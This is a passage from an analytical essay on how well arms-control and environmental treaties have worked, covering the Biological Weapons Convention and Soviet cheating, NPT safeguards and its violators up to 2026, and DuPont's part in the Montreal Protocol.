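President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, more than two years before the treaty existed. His advisers had told him that germ weapons acted slowly and unpredictably, and that nuclear weapons already deterred attacks on the United States. They also worried that poorer countries could copy an American biological arsenal cheaply. The army finished destroying its stocks in 1973, before the treaty took effect.

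This is a clear example of the selection effect. The United States met the treaty's main requirement, but not because of the treaty. At most, membership made it harder for later presidents to change course, because they would have had to withdraw publicly or cheat. Little suggests that any of them wanted a new arsenal, so this restraint has never been tested much.

The American case also shows that a government's decision to stop does not guarantee that all its agencies will comply. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that CIA officers had kept a small quantity of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order.

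Nixon said he hoped the American example would contribute to peace and understanding between nations (quoted in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, 2026), but the Soviet government did not follow that example.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. After signing the convention, it expanded this work and set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that made some medicines and vaccines and appeared to be a civilian enterprise. The armed forces also kept their own laboratories.

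*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) puts Biopreparat's workforce at more than 50,000 and reports that it prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, gave figures of about 30,000 for Biopreparat and 60,000 for the whole programme, including the military laboratories. By either count, tens of thousands of people worked on a programme their government had promised not to run, and for about 15 years no insider gave the West a full account of it.

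### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

The programme came closest to exposure in April 1979, when people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city with a military microbiology laboratory. When the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, Soviet officials said the victims had eaten infected meat sold on the black market.

The story was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally among livestock in the region and people can catch it from meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the American government to give up biological weapons, found the explanation credible after talking to Soviet doctors in the 1980s.

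Meselson took a team to the city after the Soviet Union collapsed. The KGB had removed the hospital records, so the team used a list of victims, gravestones and interviews with families to establish where people had been when they fell ill. Meselson and colleagues reported 77 cases, 66 of them fatal, in *Science* in 1994. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill, a match that contaminated meat would not explain.

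Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes from the KGB. This separate evidence, from 42 autopsies, showed that the victims had breathed in the bacteria. The death toll is less certain. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* puts it at more than 100, while Meselson's team could identify 66 deaths.

The study proved that anthrax had escaped from the laboratory, but it did not show what the laboratory was for. The purpose mattered because the convention allows research on defences against disease. People who had worked in the programme supplied the evidence of its purpose.

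### Defectors, an admission and failed visits

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Alibek went to the United States in 1992. Between them they described the programme's organisation, its size and how it deceived outsiders.

Britain and the United States did not take Pasechnik's evidence to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. They also avoided accusing Moscow publicly, partly to protect Mikhail Gorbachev, whose cooperation they needed on nuclear arms and German reunification. In May 1990 their ambassadors protested privately in Moscow. The Soviet government denied everything but agreed to let experts from both countries visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Staff cleaned up beforehand and kept the visitors away from some equipment. Chayes and Chayes expected a breach of the missile defence treaty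 to damage relations as a whole. Britain and the United States responded to this far larger breach with quiet diplomacy because they wanted other things from Moscow more.

In early 1992 Boris Yeltsin changed the official account by acknowledging to President Bush that the programme had existed. In April he banned any further work that broke the convention, and in May he told a Russian newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites, beginning with non-military ones.

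Western teams visited Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited sites in the United States and Britain, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The three governments then failed to agree on rules for visiting the military laboratories. Russia demanded equal access to Western military sites, including sites in other countries, and the talks faded out around 1996. Outsiders never got into the Russian military laboratories, the sites they most wanted to see. According to New Paradigms Forum, President Putin has since returned to denying that the programme ever existed.

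### What the Soviet leadership believed

Some Soviet officials may have thought they were only keeping up with the Americans. Alibek said he and his colleagues had assumed that the Americans had a secret programme. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he joined a Soviet delegation to former American weapons sites and found them abandoned or converted to other uses. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report that the Americans were cheating.

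American intelligence may have encouraged the belief. The historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported that, around the time of Nixon's renunciation, the FBI used double agents to tell Moscow that secret American work was continuing. Nobody has shown how much weight Soviet leaders gave these reports. If they believed them, the deception helped create the kind of fear that leads both sides to race in a prisoner's dilemma.

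The Soviet programme had motives besides fear. In the early 1970s the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov and others persuaded the leadership that new genetic methods offered great military possibilities, and the programme gave scientists money that was otherwise hard to get. These motives would have existed whatever the Americans were doing. The leaders knew that they were breaking the treaty. In May 1990 Lev Zaikov, who supervised military industry for the Politburo, described the programme to Gorbachev in a memorandum.

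The treaty probably gave the programme some cover. It allowed vaccine and defence work, which provided an innocent explanation for suspicious buildings, and Western governments gave less attention to biological weapons once they had banned them. But Soviet military research would have been secret anyway, and secrecy meant the weapons could not deter an enemy who didn't know about them. Without the treaty, Britain and the United States would also have had no legal ground for demanding visits in 1990, when the programme was still running. The treaty failed to restrain the Soviet Union for most of two decades, but it is harder to show that the world would have been safer without it.

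### The inspection plan that failed in 2001

In the 1990s the members tried to add inspections to the treaty. A group of government experts studied possible methods, and from 1995 diplomats negotiated a protocol, a supplementary treaty that would have bound only the states that joined it. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant sites, such as biodefence laboratories and large vaccine plants. Inspectors from a new organisation would have visited some of these at random and asked about unclear declarations. A member could also have requested an investigation of a suspect site, but a majority of an executive council would have had to support it.

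In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, objected that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities" (quoted by Wasil and colleagues). He also argued that the visits would endanger trade secrets and American defences against biological attack. A drug company may spend years developing a production process that a trained visitor could understand in an afternoon. Pfizer's experience with the Russian visitors had not reassured the industry.

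When few sites are guilty, even fairly accurate inspections can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10,000 sites have suitable equipment and ten of them are working on weapons. If inspectors flag 80 per cent of the guilty sites and 5 per cent of the innocent ones, they will flag eight guilty sites and about 500 innocent ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of the alarms will be right. A second check of the flagged sites, with the same error rates, raises that to about 20 per cent. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, but if one team wrongly flags a vaccine plant, the next may well do so for the same reason.

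Supporters of the protocol, including most European governments, replied that it did not have to catch every violator. Declarations and visits would force a violator to keep a false story consistent over many years and give other governments grounds to ask questions. Trade secrets could have the same protection as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Britain and other countries had run practice visits at commercial plants and reported that such protection worked. Barbara Rosenberg of the Federation of American Scientists added that American negotiators had insisted on weakening the inspections, which their government then called too weak.

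Iraq provides some evidence that inspectors can find a hidden biological programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to making biological weapons. But Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions, and the inspectors had much wider powers than the protocol would have given them.

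Addressing one American objection would also have worsened the other, since more thorough visits would detect more cheating and expose more secrets. The government could have asked for a different balance between detection and secrecy, but at the end of 2001 it proposed ending the negotiations.

### Accusations that nobody can settle

Without inspectors, governments publish their own judgements of one another's compliance. The latest American report to surface by late 2026 is the State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which also covers the United States' own compliance. According to The Washington Times (2025), it raised concerns about research in Russia, North Korea and Iran, and said that China's military had continued, with help from AI, to work on germs and toxins with possible military uses. The Atlantic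 Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* goes further and says Russia and North Korea are known to have active offensive programmes. Most of the evidence for these judgements is secret, and no international body has tested it.

In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, claimed that the United States and its allies were breaking the convention through more than 300 laboratories around the world. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) noted that he offered no documented evidence. The Soviet record is a reason to take American suspicions of Russia more seriously than Medvedev's claims, but a government that trusts neither side has no neutral finding to consult.

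The treaty's members exchange annual reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks, but nobody checks the reports. Wasil and colleagues put the treaty's permanent support staff at three people.

### Talks on verification, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 the members created a working group to strengthen the convention and put compliance and verification on the agenda for the first time since 2001. The American position had softened somewhat by then. *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the U.S. Approach* (2021) had urged the members to abandon "all-or-nothing mindsets" and look for new ways to improve compliance.

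President Trump went further in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the idea brilliant, according to Responsible Statecraft.

The details did not follow that year. The Trench reports that the United States submitted no working paper to the group's December session. Instead, the under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, spoke on 15 December at a lunchtime event. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among its questions. DiNanno suggested using AI to help states fill in their annual reports, to flag worrying research and to improve the screening of DNA orders. He said little about verification itself, except that AI could "possibly support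 eventual verification measures".

AI could help find inconsistencies in published research, trade data and national reports, but it would not give inspectors the right to enter buildings. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a verification system that the members have not agreed to. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, accepts that AI cannot fill the verification gap by itself, but considers President Trump's interest more valuable than the technical idea and argues that diplomats should use that interest before it fades.

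The working group's members agreed in principle that the treaty's 2027 review conference should set up a new group on compliance and verification, but they disagreed about what it should discuss. In February 2026 the United States wanted to limit verification to the bans on having weapons and the duty to destroy them. Other states wanted to cover more of the treaty, and some wanted to include its promise of cooperation in peaceful biology. Some delegations insisted that only legally binding measures could work, while others favoured a mixture of binding and non-binding ones. In August the United States again questioned the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

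By the end of the August session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, but the group decides by consensus, so any state can still reject the whole package. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identified export controls on biological materials and equipment as one of the hardest disputes. Exporting countries want to be free to refuse a sale, and importing countries want to be able to challenge the refusal.

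The group had one session left, scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, expected a deal but warned that without one the whole process "risks imploding". Some delegates were privately wondering whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which could help with investigating biological attacks but does not ban states from making the weapons.

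## The nuclear treaty, its inspectors and its violators

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Unlike the biological convention, it has permanent inspectors, who work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Some proposals for governing AI take the agency as a model. Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran all secretly broke the treaty's rules, and North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons. Yet far fewer states have nuclear weapons than many governments expected in the 1960s.

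### An unequal bargain

The treaty allows five members to keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They must not help other states get such weapons. All other members promise never to make or acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice, under a "supreme interests" clause like those in the superpowers' arms control agreements.

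This was a good trade for a government that did not want a bomb but feared its neighbour might build one, because it gave up little and got inspectors in its neighbour's country. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, the treaty's supporters argue that the information from inspections reduces uncertainty about other states' intentions and makes the consequences of cheating more serious.

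The treaty's right to peaceful nuclear technology is also a weakness. Power stations mostly run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that readily splits. The same kind of enrichment plant can also produce the 90 per cent that bomb designers prefer. Plutonium separated from spent reactor fuel can likewise be used in reactors or bombs. A state can therefore lawfully come close to making a bomb and then leave the treaty.

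### How safeguards work

The IAEA's checks, which it calls safeguards, resemble a financial audit. A government declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of its plants, and inspectors compare these declarations with what they find. At a power station, they can count the fuel assemblies. Plants that handle powder, liquid or gas are harder to audit because nobody can measure their contents exactly.

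Suppose a plant that handles plutonium starts the year with 500 kg of it, receives 3,000 kg and ships out 2,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left, but inspectors find 590. The missing 10 kg would be enough for a bomb. But if the measurements are accurate only to within 1 per cent of the 3,000 kg, a gap of up to 30 kg could arise without any theft. Inspectors therefore also seal containers so they can tell whether anyone has opened them, and install cameras to record movements between visits.

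The agency plans its work around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. It also sets targets for how soon inspectors should notice that such an amount is missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|
| **Separated plutonium** | 8 kg | 1 month |
| **Plutonium in spent fuel** | 8 kg | 3 months |
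| **Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more)** | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| **Low-enriched uranium** | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The targets roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts, but they leave little margin for the most dangerous materials. The agency estimates that a state with plutonium metal could shape it into weapon parts in seven to ten days, so an alarm after a month might come too late. Skilled designers may also need less than 8 kg of plutonium, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg.

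The International Atomic Energy Agency has almost no power to punish violators. Its 35-member board can report them to the UN Security Council, where the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty each have a veto.

### Iraq's undeclared buildings

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. In the 1980s inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found all the declared fuel in place. In other buildings on the site, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a weapon. The inspectors did not look there because they went only where Iraq had declared nuclear material.

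After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to seize its declared reactor fuel and make a single bomb before anyone could react. The Gulf War interrupted that work in January 1991. The Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. In June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. Over the next few years, they uncovered and dismantled the programme.

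In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement meant to expose undeclared nuclear work. A state that accepts it has to report its uranium mines, its research on nuclear fuel and the factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there, and swab surfaces to test for traces of uranium and plutonium. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so a government that is hiding nuclear work can refuse it.

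The inspectors assessed Iraq's nuclear programme more accurately than the governments that distrusted them. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway and found no revived programme.

### North Korea's way out

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but put off inspections until 1992. It said it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained less than 100 grams. Inspectors tested this claim with samples from the plant. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows how long ago someone purified the plutonium. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, so it had probably made more than it admitted.

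The IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites that American satellites had photographed. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium, the oil deliveries stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors.

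In January 2003 North Korea left the treaty on one day's notice, claiming that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, more than 13 years after inspectors had caught the country's false declaration. North Korea was hard to punish even before it had the bomb, because China opposed sanctions in the 1990s and an attack would have put Seoul at risk from North Korean artillery.

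North Korea violated the treaty and then withdrew from it, so it is no longer a party, at least by its own account. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before withdrawing. This closes a legal loophole but gives other countries little leverage over a state that already has nuclear weapons.

### The Khan network

States that want a bomb can get some of the designs and equipment from abroad. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch engineering firm that served the European enrichment company Urenco. He took designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, back to Pakistan and built up its enrichment programme with parts from European suppliers. From the late 1980s, he and his partners used similar suppliers to sell equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

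Libya tried to buy a complete enrichment plant and also received a bomb design. Investigators estimate that it paid up to about $100 million. Workshops in Malaysia, Turkey, South Africa and elsewhere made the parts, and traders in Dubai arranged shipment. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a ship bound for Libya diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts on board. Two months later Libya announced it would give up its nuclear programme.

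The middlemen's clearest motive was profit. Khan also talked of national pride and of breaking a Western monopoly. North Korea may have paid partly in missile technology, which would suggest that some Pakistani officials knew of the deal. In February 2004 Khan confessed on television, said he had acted without the government's authority, and received a pardon the next day. Pakistan confined him to his house for five years but never tried him. European courts imprisoned a few of his associates, a modest penalty for helping three governments towards a bomb.

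Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so the treaty did not forbid it to export centrifuges. In April 2004 the Security Council addressed this gap with Resolution 1540, which requires every state, whatever treaties it has signed, to outlaw private dealing in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to control exports of related materials. A committee collects reports on how states carry out these duties but has no inspectors to verify them.

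### Iran, from exposure to war

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed that Iran, an NPT member since 1970, was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors then established that Iran had concealed enrichment work for 18 years, some of it done with equipment from Khan's network. Iran said it wanted fuel for power stations. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the council imposed sanctions that December. Iran kept installing centrifuges as the sanctions grew heavier.

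In 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium and to apply the Additional Protocol, and the other governments lifted most of their nuclear sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, instead of two or three months, which would give other governments much more time to respond if it cheated. Critics objected that the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years.

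President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. A year later Iran began to exceed those limits in steps, and in 2021 it started enriching to 60 per cent and stopped applying the Additional Protocol. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one side stopped cooperating and the other followed. But Iran enriched uranium well beyond what a power station needs, and reaching 60 per cent takes nearly all the enrichment work required for a weapon.

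On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, mainly over unexplained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft and missiles hit the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. In September UN sanctions came back into effect after Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the 2015 deal that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Russia and China rejected the sanctions' return as unlawful.

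The strikes damaged the plants but also ended inspections that had been almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors no longer know the location of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent that they last recorded, or of another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. The 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports an IAEA estimate that this stock, if enriched further, could supply up to ten weapons.

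Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. It declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked. By November 2026 they still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and began a new war, in which nuclear sites were attacked again. The heaviest fighting wound down in April. In September Iran let inspectors visit only the Bushehr power station. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council that month, for the first time in 20 years.

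In November the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. As Libnanews pointed out, this is a failure of verification and does not prove diversion. IAEA head Rafael Grossi had told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged plants.

Iran told the agency that inspections could not resume while the United States was threatening to attack it, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. On 15 November its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended, and suggested that the real purpose of their visit was to learn how well American weapons had worked. Iran also said that the United States' offer of $20 million for information on its nuclear work might encourage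 inspectors to spy. Iran has an obvious interest in keeping inspectors out, but any government that expected an air raid might hesitate to show them its sites.

Other rulers could draw the dangerous lesson from these four cases that building a bomb is safer than complying. Iraq had ended its programme years before the American invasion. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's, and in 2011 rebels overthrew him with help from NATO aircraft. Iran was still inside the treaty and had no bomb when Israel and the United States attacked it. North Korea left, built nuclear weapons and has avoided such an attack. Each case had other causes too, but a threat works poorly if a government expects to suffer whether or not it complies. The political scientist Nicholas Miller (2019) recommended prompt and meaningful sanctions relief for states that strike a bargain.

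### Nine nuclear states

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s. Records discussed in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) indicate that his predecessor, Dwight Eisenhower, had privately thought further spread inevitable. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists only nine nuclear-armed states, the five the treaty recognises plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and Dalton (2026) notes that their nuclear ambitions mostly predated the international effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

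Several governments began work towards a bomb and then stopped. Dalton names Italy and Sweden. In 1976 South Korea dropped a plan to buy a French plutonium plant after the United States threatened to reconsider their alliance. Taiwan backed down under American pressure in the 1970s and again in 1988, when one of its nuclear scientists fled to the United States with evidence of secret work. South Africa built six bombs while outside the treaty, then dismantled them and joined in 1991. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since.

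CSIS observes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea is nearly an exception, since it secretly separated plutonium while it was a member. Kennedy's figure is a poor baseline for judging the treaty because he was warning about what might happen if governments did nothing, and many countries with the skill to build a bomb may never have wanted one.

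### How much the treaty contributed

The problem von Stein identified with the payments rule also applies to the nuclear treaty, because states that do not want nuclear weapons are the most willing to renounce them. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among treaty members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this selection effect in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty by a given year, then paired members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. Among the matched cases, the estimated chance that a state was pursuing nuclear weapons in any given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. If the matching removed the selection effect, membership cut the chance by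 more than four-fifths.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that anyone can settle the question. One government may join because it has no interest in the bomb, and another because its allies press it to give up a bomb it wants. A third may inherit membership from its predecessors and regret it, but fear that expelling inspectors would reveal its plans. All three look the same in the data because governments that want a bomb have reason to hide it. The treaty restrains only the second and third kinds, and nobody can count how many of those there are.

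Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Their study is good evidence that the treaty reduced the pursuit of nuclear weapons. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because the dates of secret programmes are uncertain and so few states have built bombs that reclassifying one or two can change the results.

### Sanctions and alliances

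Miller (2014) argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that a selection effect can also hide success. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made sanctions against states seeking the bomb a credible threat. Since then, Miller found, sanctions have failed to halt existing programmes, but the threat of them has deterred other states from starting. Governments that depend heavily on American trade or protection give up the idea in advance. Those that go ahead are isolated regimes with less to lose, so the sanctions that are imposed nearly always fail.

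Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb, and the threat of sanctions stops the 16 that depend on the United States. The other four go ahead and continue even after sanctions are imposed. Someone who counts only the sanctions imposed will record four failures in four cases and miss the 16 governments that the threat stopped.

Miller tested the argument on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, on a new list of American sanctions cases, and on the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. Both had begun their nuclear programmes before the threat of sanctions became credible, which may be why pressure could still stop them. The United States has not had to sanction a partner's government for seeking nuclear weapons since India's and Pakistan's tests in 1998 (Carnegie Endowment, 2023), which is consistent with Miller's account.

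In the discussion by Saunders and colleagues, Andrew Coe objects that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which worked with the United States to stop the spread of the bomb. Julia Macdonald points out that exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group around the same time, in the mid-1970s, to restrict sales of sensitive equipment, which makes the effect of American sanctions hard to isolate.

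A different objection is that American allies gave up the bomb because the United States promised to defend them. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined statistics with a study of South Korea and found that such guarantees made states significantly less inclined to seek nuclear weapons. But Ladha (2017), in *In the Shadow of the Umbrella*, shows that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all moved some way towards nuclear weapons despite having a guarantee. *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* argues that even a believable promise can push an ally towards its own bomb, because the ally may fear that its protector will drag it into a nuclear war.

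In South Korea the alliance and the threat of punishment were hard to separate. The country had so much to lose in 1976 because American troops were defending it, and a protector's threat to leave is a kind of sanction. The alliance explanation does not explain why countries such as Egypt and Brazil, which had no American nuclear guarantee, also stopped short of a bomb. But for allies, it may account for much of the restraint that one might credit to the treaty from a simple comparison. If so, that restraint could weaken along with the alliances. Dalton reports that some officials and analysts in Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw are again discussing whether American allies should have their own bombs.

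Punishment has also been selective. Kaplow (2015) found that states pursuing nuclear weapons were less likely to face sanctions or attacks on their nuclear plants if their treaty memberships suggested stronger support for non-proliferation. Other governments seem to have judged what a state ultimately intended, rather than simply punishing it more harshly for breaking a promise.

### The disarmament promise

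Many non-nuclear states complain that they have kept their side of the bargain while the nuclear powers have not. In January 2025 the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to SIPRI figures cited by Geo News. The world total has fallen from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but most of the cuts followed the end of the Cold War, and some arsenals are now growing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The NPT's promise of disarmament talks has no deadline or target number of warheads, and IAEA inspectors have no role in checking whether members keep it.

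The treaty's members met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026 to review how it was working, but failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reported that a major obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats, the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites had been removed. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concluded that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes.

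Disarmament divided the members too, and Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) attributed the conference's failure to those differences. To win agreement, the drafters had already removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START and any expression of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme. Seth Shelden of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons accused the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies of undermining the treaty.

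The treaty remains in force without a final document. The complaint about disarmament still affects inspections. Some non-nuclear states, including Brazil and Egypt, have resisted making the Additional Protocol compulsory because they object to accepting further duties while the nuclear powers keep their weapons.

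## How the ozone treaty changed what was profitable

The Montreal Protocol restrains companies that were selling a useful and legal product, whereas weapons treaties mostly restrain governments. Governments signed it in September 1987, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. It is the strongest case of an agreement that restrained actors who seek profit. According to Dugoua (2021), production and consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, credit the treaty with halting 99 per cent of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

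The main chemicals the ozone treaty restricted were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, car air conditioners, aerosol sprays and plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

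### Why DuPont changed sides

The American company DuPont owned more than half of the CFC production capacity in the United States and nearly a quarter of the world's. In the 1970s it promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but it lobbied against restrictions in the meantime. DuPont reasoned that any damage would be gradual, so there was time to wait for the science.

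American consumers turned against aerosols that contained CFCs, and the government banned most of them in 1978. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), American producers lost about a fifth of the world market because the United States acted alone, while European rivals went on selling. The loss left American factories with spare capacity, and CFC prices barely moved in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont had identified some substitutes by the late 1970s but stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, because customers would not buy a more expensive chemical while CFCs were still available.

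In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont publicly backed international limits in September 1986, a year before the treaty, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont later told Congress that it had acted voluntarily in 1988, because of the scientific consensus in a new report. The timing is consistent with this, since DuPont made its announcement within days of the report, which found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Earlier that month, though, DuPont's chairman had written that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", in a letter quoted in *Du Pont*, a hostile history from Greenpeace. The new report may have changed his mind. Science explains less about what DuPont did in 1986, when researchers still disagreed about what had caused the ozone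 hole. DuPont's scientists had concluded that summer that growing CFC production would deplete ozone, but they recommended a cap at existing levels, not a ban.

Fear of American regulation better explains the change in 1986. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine building up in the atmosphere. DuPont's managers expected strict rules at home unless the industry acted first. They preferred a treaty because it was likely to be milder and would bind the Europeans who had gained from the aerosol ban.

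Greenpeace stresses a third motive, control of the market for replacements. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. Making the substitutes required difficult chemistry and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep smaller competitors out. Buyers would accept the price because the coolant is a small part of a refrigerator's cost.

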